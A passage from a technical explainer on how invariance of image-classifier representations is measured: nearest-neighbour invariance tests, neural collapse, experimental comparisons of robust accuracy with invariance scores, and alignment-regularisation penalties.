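Ties between correlations cause another problem. Suppose a layer has two positions with uncorrelated, equally variable activations p and q, and the transformation swaps them. If we match p with p and q with q, each pattern has moved to the other position, so S_inv is 0. If we instead match p + q with itself and p − q with itself, apart from its sign, the patterns occupy the same positions before and after the swap, so S_inv is 1. Both choices give perfect correlations. Exact ties are unlikely in real networks, but near-ties could make the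 score unstable.

Correlations also don't detect changes in the scale of activations. If rotation halved every activation, both scores would be 1, although the representation would not be invariant in the sense of h(a(x)) = h(x). A network that responds identically to every image can also score 1 on both, because its activations can still differ between channels.

The scores also depend on a layer's coordinates. Canonical correlations stay the same under any invertible mixing of the rows, but here the rows are positions rather than channels. Multiplying one channel by 10 gives its columns more weight and can change both scores, even if the next layer cancels the multiplication. The paper lists two further limits: the method detects only linear relationships, and it may be less meaningful in architectures without a clear spatial layout.

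## The nearest-neighbour invariance test

Each normalised distance above is divided by a second distance, and the result depends on which one the tester picks. Wang and colleagues propose a test that avoids this choice by using only the order of the distances. For each transformed copy of an image, the tester finds the nearest points in representation space and calculates what share of them are copies of the same image. The invariance test score is the average of these shares.

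### The algorithm

Let A contain t transformations, including the one that leaves the image unchanged. The test has six steps:

1. Take all the held-out images of one class, such as the 4s.
2. Apply every transformation in A to every image and run the copies through the network.
3. Pool the results. With n images, the pool has nt points.
4. For each point, find the t nearest points in the pool, using the ℓ₁ distance between softmax outputs.
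5. Count how many of these t points are copies of the same image, and divide by t.
6. Average over the points in the class, repeat for the other classes, and average the class scores.

For example, suppose a class has two images, A and B, with three copies of each, one per transformation, and each representation is a single number. The copies of A have the representations 0, 1 and 5, and the copies of B have 6, 7 and 12. Each point counts as its own nearest neighbour.

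| Point | Image | Three nearest points | Share from the same image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0, 1, 5 | 3/3 |
| 1 | A | 1, 0, 5 | 3/3 |
| 5 | A | 5, 6, 7 | 1/3 |
| 6 | B | 6, 5, 7 | 2/3 |
| 7 | B | 7, 6, 5 | 2/3 |
| 12 | B | 12, 7, 6 | 3/3 |

The shares add up to 14/3, and dividing by six points gives a score of 0.78.

Multiplying all six numbers by 10 raises the per-sample distances from 5 and 6 to 50 and 60, but the score stays at 0.78 because the order of the distances doesn't change.

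Adding 100 to B's three numbers instead raises the score to 1, because every point is now closer to all the copies of its own image than to any copy of the other. But the copies of each image are as far apart as before, so the per-sample distances are still 5 and 6. A perfect score therefore means only that each point is closer to every copy of its own image than to any copy of a different one, not that the representation is invariant.

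### Two ambiguities

The test appears to count a point as one of its own neighbours. Wang and colleagues describe retrieving the "t nearest neighbors of other samples", which suggests otherwise, but they also give the range of the score as 1/t to 1, which implies that the point is included. If it were excluded, only t − 1 of its t neighbours could be copies of the same image, so the score could never exceed 80% with five transformations, but their results include several scores of 100%.

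The paper is also unclear about which points the tester should start from. The text describes starting from every transformed copy, but the printed algorithm seems to loop over only the original images. Starting from only the originals would explain why the paper says the minimum of 1/t depends on A including the unchanged image, since otherwise the original wouldn't be in the pool.

The choice of starting points affects the score. If the points at 0 and 6 are the unrotated copies in the example, starting only from them gives shares of 3/3 and 2/3, and a score of 0.83 instead of 0.78. This also leaves out the point at 5, whose neighbours mostly belong to the other image.

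### The floor

Since every point finds itself, the score can't normally fall below 1/t. This floor is 20% for the five rotations and 16.7% for the set of six brightness changes. A score of 20% is thus the worst possible result for rotation but slightly better than the worst for brightness. To put the floor at zero, we can rescale the score s:

s′ = (s − 1/t) / (1 − 1/t).

The 0.78 in the example becomes 0.67, the score we would get by leaving each point out of its own list and retrieving t − 1 neighbours instead of t.

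Even a random ordering of the neighbours would usually score above the floor. For each point, t − 1 of the other nt − 1 points are copies of the same image, so the expected rescaled score is (t − 1)/(nt − 1). In the example, this is 2/5, or 0.60 before rescaling, so the score of 0.78 is only 0.18 above chance. With 1,000 images and five transformations, the expected rescaled score is only 0.0008.

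Adding images to the pool can't raise the score of the existing points, because new points can only push copies out of the lists of neighbours. Scores from test sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

Rescaling also doesn't make scores for different transformation sets comparable. Suppose A contains only rotations by 0° and 60°, and the representations are 0 and 10 for one image and 5 and 15 for another. Every point's nearest neighbour, apart from itself, comes from the other image, so the score is 0.5 and the rescaled score is 0.

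Adding rotations by 5° and 55° gives points at 1 and 9 for the first image and at 6 and 14 for the second. Each point gains one close neighbour from its own image. The score is still 0.5, but the rescaled score rises to 0.33, even though the images move just as far between 0° and 60° as before.

### Comparing images within a class

The test measures whether copies of an image lie closer together than different images of the same class do. This is stricter than comparing the copies with images in general. In the earlier example, a rotated 4 scored 0.89 by the measure of Hernández-García and colleagues, even though other 4s were on average closer to the original than the rotated copy was. In the invariance test, those other 4s would fill most of the list of neighbours, so the score would be low.

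Pooling all ten digits would make little difference for an accurate network, whose representations of 4s and 9s are usually far apart, but it could lower the score of an inaccurate one. Suppose a network places the 60° copies of 4s among the 9s. A pool of 4s alone contains no 9s, so the test doesn't detect this confusion. Robust accuracy does detect it, which is a good reason to report both measures.

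The restriction to one class also means that the tester needs labels, which the ratios in the previous section don't require, and that class size affects the score. A class with few images has a smaller pool, which makes the test easier, but it counts as much as a large class because the final score is an average over classes. With five transformations, a random ordering scores about 26.5% on a class of ten images and 20.1% on a class of 1,000.

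### When a whole class collapses

The network that always outputs "4" has a per-sample distance of zero, but it does about as badly as possible in the invariance test. All the points in the pool coincide, so the neighbours depend on how the software breaks ties. If the software includes each point in its own list of neighbours and fills the other places at random, the score for 1,000 images and five rotations is about 20.1%. If it returns the same five points every time, the score is 0.1%, well below the supposed floor.

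The same conflict arises in a network that classifies perfectly. Under class collapse, all 4s share one representation at every angle and all 9s share another. The per-sample distance is zero and robust accuracy can be 100%, but the neighbours within each class are arbitrary.

The collapsed network is invariant by the definition h(a(x)) = h(x), so its low score is misleading. The score is low because the network doesn't distinguish one 4 from another, but the definition doesn't require it to. The collapse is a problem for someone who wants to reuse the representation, though not for someone who only wants labels. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives the example of a network that has learned to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five. If each group collapses to a single point, no new head can identify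 the original ten kinds with more than 20% accuracy.

They also found a milder version of this effect in real networks. They trained networks on two broad groups, such as odd and even digits, then retrained them to recognise the individual classes. The more the representations of the training images had collapsed before retraining, the less accurate the networks were afterwards.

### Neural collapse

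How much this conflict affects ordinary classifiers depends on how close they come to collapsing. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied three families of networks on seven image datasets in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They kept training the networks after practically every training image was classified correctly, and the representations in the last hidden layer converged towards the average for their class, a pattern they call neural collapse. The class averages also became equally far apart, the output weights lined up with them, and the networks increasingly chose the class with the nearest average. Of these changes, only the convergence within each class matters for the invariance test.

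The usual measure of collapse divides the variance within classes by the variance between class averages. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the ratio was about 10⁻⁴ on MNIST but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. A typical MNIST training image was therefore roughly a hundred times closer to its class average than the class averages were to their common centre.

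These figures come from training images without augmentation, while the invariance test uses held-out images, often with networks trained on transformed copies. Hui and colleagues measured the ratio on held-out images from five datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. The ratio didn't become negligible on any of them, even after the networks had fitted their training images perfectly. In a small preliminary experiment on MNIST, they found that earlier layers collapsed later and less than the last hidden layer.

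Augmentation seems to reduce collapse too. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) compared two versions of a large network on ImageNet. The version trained with mirrored copies of the photographs never reached 100% training accuracy, and its representations didn't collapse. A plausible reason, given in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, is that strong augmentation makes each class more varied and so harder to compress.

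Some training methods encourage collapse more directly. Supervised contrastive learning draws together the representations of all images with the same label, and *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that it often moves a whole class to one point. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that some solutions that minimise the loss don't collapse on new data, but the one with the smallest weights does, and ordinary training tends to find solutions that collapse. For collapsed networks, a low invariance test score would be weak evidence of sensitivity to rotation.

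A network could also place every test image exactly at some class average and still misclassify all of them, as *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the field, points out. If the network placed upright 4s at the average for 4 and tilted 4s at the average for 9, the per-sample distance would be large and the invariance test score low, so the two measures would agree.

### Nearly collapsed classes

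Near-collapse doesn't necessarily lower the score. Dividing the six representations in the worked example by 1,000 reduces the per-sample distances to 0.005 and 0.006, but the score is still 0.78. The score depends on whether the distances between copies of the same image shrink by a larger factor than the distances between different images.

Ordinary augmented training does little to keep the copies of an image closer to each other than to other images, but an alignment penalty can do this even while the representations of the whole class move closer together. This may be how some of Wang and colleagues' MNIST networks reached 100%.

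The small differences that remain can also be informative. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five new labels. The representations collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster still contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. They split the clusters without using the original labels and trained a linear classifier on the result. After they matched the clusters to class names, the classifier identified the ten classes with 93% accuracy on test images.

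The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. They also appeared in a second type of network but not in a third. When the merged classes resembled each other, as bicycles and motorcycles do, the network often mixed them. These results show that the neighbours in a nearly collapsed class need not be arbitrary. But Yang and colleagues studied differences between classes, so their results don't establish whether copies of one photograph stay closer together than two photographs of different dogs.

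Wang and colleagues measure distances at the softmax output, which is more prone to collapse than the hidden layers. Training rewards the network for assigning a probability of 1 to the class "4" for every image of a 4, so the outputs for all confidently classified 4s are almost the same, even if their hidden representations differ.

Rounding makes this worse. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) calculate that in 32-bit arithmetic the highest probability rounds to exactly 1 when its logit exceeds the logarithm of the sum of the other logits' exponentials by about 16.6. The logits 9, −9 and −9 meet this condition. The other probabilities stay above zero until this gap reaches about 88, so the neighbours can usually still be ranked, but the ranking depends on differences of about one ten-millionth or less.

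A low score on a well-trained classifier is therefore ambiguous, particularly on an easy dataset such as MNIST. The copies of each image may be far apart, or different images in a class may be very close together. Comparing the per-sample distance with the distance between class averages helps distinguish these cases. If the copies are far apart relative to the distance between class averages, the network is sensitive to the transformation. If they are close together and the score is still low, the class has probably collapsed.

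### The choice of distance

Wang and colleagues report that using other distances can change the scores but barely changes the ranking of the training methods they compared. This may not hold for other networks. The scores can change because the choice of distance can affect which image is nearest. Suppose an image's representation is (0, 0), its rotated copy's is (3, 3) and another image's is (5, 0). The other image is nearer by ℓ₁ distance (5 against 6), but the copy is nearer by Euclidean distance (4.2 against 5).

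The choice of layer can matter just as much. At the softmax output, for example, multiplying the logits by 10 can change the order of the distances. Suppose a two-class network's logit for an image's correct class exceeds the other logit by 0.2, and the same difference is 0.5 for the image's rotated copy and 0.05 for another image. The other image is closer to the original before the multiplication, and the rotated copy is closer after it.

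| | Image | Rotated copy | Other image | Nearer to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the class | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 | Other image |
| Probability after multiplying logits by 10 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.62 | Rotated copy |

The labels haven't changed, and the other image is still nearer at the logits, but the more confident network would score higher at the softmax output.

Measuring at the logits avoids this effect and most of the rounding problem. Cain's results on nearest neighbours suggest that the score depends on the coordinates at hidden layers, but two networks that compute the same function always get the same score at the softmax output.

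### Computing cost

The test needs the same predictions as robust accuracy, plus the distance between every pair of points in each class. With 1,000 images and five transformations, a class has 5,000 points and about 12.5 million pairs, so ten classes have 125 million. Pooling the classes would raise this to 1.25 billion. Either number is manageable when each output contains only ten probabilities.

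ImageNet's validation set is larger overall but has only 50 photographs per class. With five transformations, its 1,000 classes have about 31 million pairs in total, though each comparison involves 1,000 probabilities instead of ten.

The number of transformations is a bigger obstacle, because the number of pairs grows with the square of that number. With the 775 combinations of rotation and shift that Engstrom and colleagues tested, a class of 1,000 images would produce 775,000 points and about 300 billion pairs. A tester could save time by using fewer images, but would need to use the same images for every network, because a high score is easier to reach with a smaller pool.

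## What experiments on trained networks have found

Sevetlidis deliberately built networks whose labels stay the same while their representations vary. Wang and colleagues looked for the same combination in networks trained in more usual ways, and measured both robust accuracy and the nearest-neighbour invariance score. Several of their networks were about equally robust but had very different invariance scores. The other experiments below compare invariance with ordinary accuracy, so they are weaker evidence about robust accuracy.

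### Robust accuracy and invariance in the same networks

Wang and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST and ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They tested each network on three sets of transformations. The rotation set contains five angles from 0° to 60°. The texture set contains the original image and four versions with progressively less fine detail. The contrast set contains the image and its negative, each at full, half and quarter brightness.

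They compared eight ways of training. The baseline used only the original images, and plain augmentation added transformed copies with the original labels. The other six also added a penalty on the difference between the logits for an image and those for its transformed copy. Each of the six measured that difference in a different way: ℓ₁ distance, squared ℓ₂ distance, cosine similarity, Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Wasserstein metric, or a discriminator, which is a small classifier trained to tell the logits of originals from those of copies.

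Wang and colleagues trained the networks on only two members of each set, such as 0° and 60°, and so tested them on angles not used in training. For each penalty, they tried eight weights between 10⁻⁷ and 1 and kept the one with the highest robust accuracy, so a different weight might have given a higher invariance score. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

The table shows three pairs of results, in percent, with the spread across seeds. The last column rescales the invariance score so that its floor (20% for rotation and 16.7% for contrast) becomes zero.

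| Test | Training | Robust accuracy | Invariance score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation | Plain augmentation | 93.6 ± 0.3 | 58.3 ± 2.2 | 48 |
| MNIST, rotation | Cosine penalty | 93.5 ± 0.1 | 29.1 ± 0.6 | 11 |
| MNIST, contrast | Squared ℓ₂ penalty | 97.4 ± 0.6 | 41.3 ± 0.4 | 30 |
| MNIST, contrast | Discriminator penalty | 97.7 ± 0.6 | 20.0 ± 0.1 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | Baseline | 15.3 ± 1.1 | 47.3 ± 0.6 | 34 |
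| CIFAR-10, rotation | ℓ₁ penalty | 50.7 ± 2.6 | 40.7 ± 1.4 | 26 |

In the first pair, robust accuracy differs by 0.1 points, less than the sampling error on 10,000 test images. The invariance scores differ by 29 points, many times the spread across seeds. With plain augmentation, the five points nearest to a copy of a digit included the copy itself and, on average, about 1.9 of the digit's four other copies, compared with about 0.5 of the other copies with the cosine penalty.

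The discriminator network in the second pair did even worse, finding about 0.2 of the five other copies. The baseline, which was trained without negatives, had almost the same invariance score (20.7%) but a robust accuracy of only 26.0%. Training with the discriminator therefore raised robust accuracy by 72 points without raising the invariance score. One likely reason is that the discriminator compares a batch of originals with a batch of copies without information about which copy belongs to which original. Like the population distance, it can't detect when images trade places.

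The discriminator network scored almost exactly 20.0% with every seed, which is curious because that is the floor for five transformations and the contrast set has six. If the test left one out, the rescaled score would be 0 instead of 4, but the conclusion would be the same.

Robust accuracy and invariance seem to move in opposite directions in the third pair only because of one odd result, the ℓ₁ network's invariance score. The other six networks trained with rotated photographs scored between 54.5% and 55.7%, so only the ℓ₁ network scored below the baseline. In the other five combinations of dataset and transformation set, the ℓ₁ and squared ℓ₂ penalties gave scores within 1.5 points of each other, but here they differ by 14.5 points. The spread across seeds is too small to explain this gap, so the cause may be a problem with that experiment.

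Even without the ℓ₁ network, the CIFAR-10 rotation results show that the two measures can change by very different amounts. Plain augmentation raised robust accuracy from 15.3% to 49.0%, but the invariance score only from 47.3% to 54.6%. Rotating a photograph can change the label the network predicts while leaving the network's output closer to its outputs for copies of the same photograph than to its outputs for other photographs.

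The texture results on CIFAR-10 are better evidence that a high invariance score doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy. With the squared ℓ₂ penalty, the invariance score was 100%, meaning that the points nearest to an image were always its own copies. Robust accuracy was only 79.4%, but clean accuracy was also low, at 82.0%. The theory predicts roughly this for a nearly invariant network, because removing detail adds few errors but the network still makes the errors it made on the original photographs.

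Across the eight ways of training, robust accuracy and invariance rise together for some combinations of dataset and transformation. Their rank correlation is 0.83 for MNIST rotation, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the networks in the same order. It is close to zero for MNIST contrast and CIFAR-10 rotation, and between about 0.5 and 0.7 for the other three combinations. With only eight networks in each comparison, a correlation of 0.6 could easily be due to chance.

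### Distant copies or crowded classes

The low MNIST scores could come from distant copies or from crowded classes. Crowding is plausible because two softmax outputs that each assign a probability of at least 0.99 to the digit 4 are at most 0.02 apart in ℓ₁ distance. Wang and colleagues don't report distances alongside the scores, so we can't tell from the two MNIST pairs alone which explanation is right.

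The logit distances in their 2020 preprint are more direct evidence. After plain augmentation, the logits of digits rotated by 60° were about 39 times as far from those of the original digits as they were after worst-case augmentation with a penalty. Crowding can't explain this gap, although a difference in logit scale might explain some of it.

One failed training run suggests that the test can give a low invariance score to a network that barely distinguishes its inputs. For MNIST textures, the network with the Kullback–Leibler penalty had an average accuracy of 68.7%, with a spread of 41 points. These numbers fit two runs with an accuracy of about 98% and one of about 10%, which is no better than guessing. By the same reasoning, the invariance scores were about 100%, 100% and 28%. The failed network had the lowest score, although it probably gave nearly the same output for every digit,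 which makes it close to invariant by definition.

### Accurate networks with less invariant features

Hernández-García and colleagues trained a network with nine convolutional layers and 1.3 million parameters, using random geometric transformations and changes of brightness and contrast. It reached a test accuracy of 91.5%, but they found that its features were no more invariant than raw pixels under milder versions of the same transformations.

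They also tracked the ratio of the distance between copies of the same image to the distance between images in general. This ratio kept rising during training, so the network became relatively less invariant as it learned to classify.

That result comes from one architecture, which Hernández-García and colleagues trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Theory suggests that small weights help a network discard irrelevant information, so weight decay might have made the features more invariant.

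*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* compares learned invariance with invariance built into the architecture, using small networks with five fully connected layers trained on MNIST digits without the 9s. In the network with built-in invariance, the first layer applies the same weights to every orientation of the digit and pools the results, so the later layers receive the same input regardless of the digit's orientation. The other network has no such restriction and learns from transformed copies of the digits.

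The paper tested rotations by multiples of 90° and three sideways shifts that wrap around the edge of the image, and averaged the results over four seeds.

| | Rotation, built-in | Rotation, augmentation | Shifts, built-in | Shifts, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.6% | 94.0% | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| Logit error | 0 | 98.6 | 0 | 50.8 |
| Saliency similarity | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

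The logit error is half the average squared distance between the logits for an image and those for its transformed copy. A value of 98.6 means the logits typically move by about 14, so the invariance is not exact. But the measure isn't normalised, so it doesn't show whether 14 is large compared with the distance between the logits for two different digits.

Saliency similarity compares maps of the pixels that most influenced the prediction, after rotating the maps back to a common orientation. The value of 0.17 suggests that the network relied on different parts of the same digit at different angles. It may exaggerate the difference, because the method discards every pixel with less than 90% of the strongest influence, which can leave little overlap between two broadly similar maps. However, a version trained with an invariance penalty reached 0.95, so a trained network can score well on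 this measure.

The paper also made two-dimensional plots of the representations just before the output layer. Different orientations of one digit often landed far apart but still within the region for their class. One would expect this pattern if training rewarded only correct labels, though such plots can distort large distances.

These accuracies are averages over transformed images. For the built-in network, accuracy and robust accuracy are equal because its label never changes under the four rotations. The augmented network has an average error of 6% over the four rotations, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 94%. The comparison shows that networks with similar average accuracy can differ greatly in invariance, but it doesn't show that these two were similarly robust.

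*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* makes a similar comparison with more accurate networks. It trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten with built-in rotation equivariance on randomly rotated digits from 0 to 8. All twenty were more than 98% accurate. The paper measured how far their representations moved when images were rotated by multiples of 45°, usually using 50 images.

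The networks with built-in equivariance were more invariant than the ordinary networks when measured by normalised Euclidean distance in the hidden features or by the softmax outputs. The ordinary networks were more invariant by normalised cosine similarity, but without the normalisation, cosine similarity also favoured the equivariant networks. The paper suggests that the equivariant networks kept copies of an image closer together, while the ordinary ones spread different images further apart. Networks with similar accuracy can thus differ in invariance, but which kind is more invariant depends on the measure.

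In another experiment in the same paper, pretrained networks tended to be slightly more accurate than networks trained from random weights, but their hidden features were less invariant. The task was to classify ships in overhead images, where no direction is naturally up. Each of four architectures was trained five times from random weights and five times from weights learned on ImageNet. The pretrained features may be less invariant because most objects in ImageNet have a usual way up, so a network can learn to classify them without learning to ignore orientation. The difference in invariance was less clear at the softmax output.

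### The effect of augmentation

Hernández-García and colleagues compared the layers of a network trained with augmentation to the raw pixels, but not to the layers of a network trained without it. Their result therefore doesn't show whether augmentation made the features more invariant.

*SEIS* makes that comparison with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version was trained with augmentation (small random rotations, shifts and changes of size) and the other without. In the deepest layer, augmentation raised the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41 and the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62. Larger versions of the network showed the same trend. In a network trained to outline objects, augmentation raised the invariance score at the end of the encoder from about 0.09 to 0.18.

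The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper gives an invariance score of about 0.34 for the deepest layer of a ResNet-18 with standard training. If that network was also trained without these transformations, scores for the same setup can differ by 0.06, almost half the apparent effect of augmentation. But the direction agrees with the results of Wang and colleagues, where plain augmentation raised the invariance score for every combination of dataset and transformation set:

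| | Baseline | Plain augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, texture | 92.4% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, rotation | 20.6% | 58.3% |
| MNIST, contrast | 20.7% | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-10, texture | 44.7% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 47.3% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 53.1% | 67.5% |

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* likewise found that hidden features and softmax outputs became more invariant during augmented training on rotated digits. Augmentation usually increases invariance, but the size of the increase varies widely, and representations often remain far from invariant.

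The two papers agree less about how invariance develops during training. In the experiment by Hernández-García and colleagues, relative invariance worsened throughout, whereas *SEIS* reports that its scores settled within the first ten passes through the data. The measures, networks and transformations all differ, and only the SEIS experiment used weight decay, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the results.

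A low SEIS invariance score also doesn't necessarily mean that the head receives a varying representation. The score depends on where in the image a layer responds, but in a ResNet the next step averages the responses over all positions. If a shift moves a pattern of responses from left to right, the score falls, but the average may stay the same. *SEIS* uses this averaging to explain why, at one layer, a network trained only to classify was less invariant than one that also learned to outline objects. Because the averaging discards positions, classification doesn't require the network to keep responses in the same place.

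### When the data change

*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* tested learned invariance on unfamiliar images by gradually blending images of digits with pictures of clothing and measuring how much each network's output probabilities changed under the transformations. This invariance error rose quickly with even slight blending in networks trained with data augmentation, but stayed low in networks with built-in invariance, which also kept more of their original accuracy. The invariance result is clearer than the accuracy result because it is hard to say what the right label is for an image that is half digit and half shirt.

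*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* is more favourable to augmentation. On several unfamiliar datasets, the hidden features of networks trained with augmentation were almost as invariant as those of networks with built-in equivariance, and much more invariant than those of untrained networks. But at the softmax output, the networks with built-in equivariance were more invariant than the augmented ones. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since both found that augmentation gave less invariant outputs than a built-in restriction when the data changed.

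High invariance on very unfamiliar images could come from the same insensitivity that makes an untrained network's softmax outputs look invariant, so it may not be a sign of success either.

### Accuracy and invariance across many networks

Other researchers have compared many networks and found that more accurate ones tend to score higher on certain measures of invariance. Petrini and colleagues trained 15 architectures on CIFAR-10 and measured how far small, smooth deformations moved each network's output, relative to random noise of the same size. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between this ratio R and test error was 0.97. The relationship was roughly

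test error ≈ 0.2 √R.

A network with an R of 1, which is equally sensitive to deformations and noise, would have a test error of about 20%, and one with an R of 0.01 would have an error of about 2%. Before training, R was close to 1 for every architecture tested. Training reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in the more modern ones.

This is strong evidence of a relationship, but R also improves when a network becomes more sensitive to noise. Sensitivity to deformations alone predicted test error much less accurately. Petrini and colleagues found that more training data consistently made networks more sensitive to noise, while sensitivity to deformations rose in some cases and fell in others. They suggest that accurate networks need outputs that change sharply near the boundaries between classes, which would make them more sensitive to small input changes in general.

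LeNet is an exception to the rule that accurate networks have a low R. On MNIST, Petrini and colleagues found that its R stayed above 1 after training, so deformations changed its output more than noise did. The LeNet baseline trained by Wang and colleagues classified 99.2% of MNIST digits correctly. The two groups trained their networks separately, but together their results suggest that a network can solve an easy task without much relative stability. The formula for CIFAR-10 doesn't apply to MNIST.

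Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compared 150 ImageNet models, from early convolutional networks to large transformers. They define effective invariance as

EI = √(p · p′) if the two labels agree, and 0 otherwise,

where p and p′ are the model's confidence in its label for the original and transformed image. They averaged EI over the images in a test set, using rotations by 90°, 180° and 270° and, separately, conversion to greyscale.

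On four test sets, the correlation between EI and accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.93. It was also above 0.90 when Deng and colleagues used rotations to test 90 models trained on CIFAR-10. They found a similar relationship for a single model across many corrupted versions of ImageNet, so EI may help estimate accuracy on unlabeled images.

However, EI measures confident agreement between labels, which differs from invariance as defined here. The imaginary network gave the upright 4 a probability of 0.98 and the 4 at 60° a probability of 0.67, so its EI is 0.81. A network that gave both images the same probabilities, with 0.67 for a 4, would score only 0.67 despite being perfectly invariant at its output. Deng and colleagues intend this, because they don't think a model should count as highly invariant when its confidence is low.

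Some correlation between label agreement and accuracy is inevitable, because the labels must agree when a model labels both versions of an image correctly. If it mislabels one of them, the wrong label could be any of the 999 other ImageNet classes, so agreement is less likely. Average confidence correlated less well with accuracy on unusual images, so confidence alone doesn't explain the result.

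Distances between softmax outputs gave weaker results. Deng and colleagues also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical measure of the difference between two distributions. On the ordinary ImageNet validation set, its correlation with accuracy was −0.86, so models whose outputs changed less were usually more accurate. On three harder datasets, the correlation was between −0.30 and 0.13. A model that is unsure about everything can have a small divergence despite low accuracy, because its outputs for an image and its copy can both be flat.

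### Why a correlation isn't a guarantee

These correlations are compatible with the examples of robust networks that aren't invariant, because a correlation describes what is typical of the networks people train. A guarantee would have to hold for every network, so one counterexample disproves it.

Even with a correlation of 0.93, models with the same accuracy can differ considerably in EI. If the relationship is linear and the scatter is even, the standard deviation of EI among such models is about 37% of that across the whole collection, since √(1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.37. A correlation this strong may be acceptable for choosing between many models, but it is a poor basis for a claim about one of them.

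The correlations may also come from shared causes, such as a better architecture or more training data, which can improve both accuracy and stability. For example, Deng and colleagues found that models trained on extra data tended to have both higher accuracy and higher EI. Wang and colleagues kept the architecture and original training images the same within each comparison and changed only the transformed copies and penalties. With those shared causes largely removed, the networks' ranking by robust accuracy was sometimes almost unrelated to their ranking by invariance.

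EI also depends only on a model's outputs, so applying Sevetlidis's construction to all 150 ImageNet models could make their hidden representations less invariant without changing the correlation.

Deng and colleagues also caution that networks with built-in rotation invariance might not follow the same relationship as the ordinary models they tested, since the predictions of such networks could be stable at almost any level of accuracy.

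### Larger and newer models

Most of the networks in these experiments are small or old. LeNet dates from the 1990s, and the fully connected network that learned rotated digits had only 230,000 parameters. The 150 ImageNet models are larger and more varied, but the study that tested them measured only their outputs.

*SEIS* includes some larger models trained on ImageNet, although their architectures are also several years old. It measures their layers under rotations of up to 15°, small shifts and small changes in size, using photographs from ten easily recognised classes.

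| Model | Type | Invariance score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | Convolutional | 0.28 at its highest, in the late layers |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.14 at the output |
| Mixer-B/16 | Processes image patches without convolution or attention | about 0.09 in the late layers |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | mostly 0.03 to 0.06 across layers |

The transformer's low scores are weak evidence about the input to its usual classification head. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and usually adds a class token, an extra vector that collects information from the patches for the head. *SEIS* excludes this token because it has no position in the image. The patch representations can vary a lot while the class token varies much less. The scores are still relevant to someone who wants to reuse the patch representations.

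The training objective also affects how invariant larger networks are. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* compared four large convolutional networks on mirrored ImageNet photographs. SimCLR was the most invariant. Its contrastive objective brings together the representations of differently transformed copies of an image, including mirrored ones. DINO, which like SimCLR learned without labels but had no contrastive objective, was less invariant. How it ranked against the two networks trained with labels depended on the distance measure.

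The newer DINOv2 fits the same general pattern. When Shifman and Weiss shifted photographs by one pixel, its nearest neighbours changed much more often than its labels. Current image encoders may behave differently, because they learn from much larger and more varied collections. Deng and colleagues found that extra training data seemed to improve accuracy and EI more reliably than augmentation, but they compared only three networks trained on extra data with 14 augmented ones. EI depends only on outputs, so that finding doesn't show whether more data also makes hidden representations more invariant.

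## Training a model to be invariant

Augmentation usually makes representations somewhat more invariant, but only as a side effect of learning the labels. Alignment regularisation penalises the variation directly. For an image x with label y and a transformed copy a(x), a typical training objective is

loss(f(x), y) + loss(f(a(x)), y) + λ · d(h(x), h(a(x))).

The first two terms are ordinary augmented training. The third is the penalty, and λ sets its weight relative to the classification loss. The choices of distance d, layer, transformed copy and λ each affect how much the penalty improves robustness and how much it reduces accuracy.

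### Which distance

Wang and colleagues compared six penalties on the logits. The table shows the value of each penalty when the imaginary network's logits are (6, 1, 2) for the upright 4 and (3, 1, 2) for the 4 at 60°. It also lists changes each penalty fails to detect.

| Penalty | Value for the two 4s | Undetected change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ distance | 3 | None |
| Squared ℓ₂ distance | 9 | None |
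| Cosine similarity | 0.96 (1 is best) | Multiplying all of one copy's logits by the same positive number |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | 0.31 | Adding the same number to all of one copy's logits |
| Wasserstein metric | Needs a batch of images | Images trading places |
| Discriminator | Needs a batch of images | Images trading places |

The KL value depends on which distribution comes first. Wang and colleagues put the original first, and the opposite order gives 0.62.

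A rotation could halve every logit, and so change every probability, without affecting the cosine similarity. The invariance test compares softmax outputs, so this may be why the cosine penalty gave MNIST networks such low scores.

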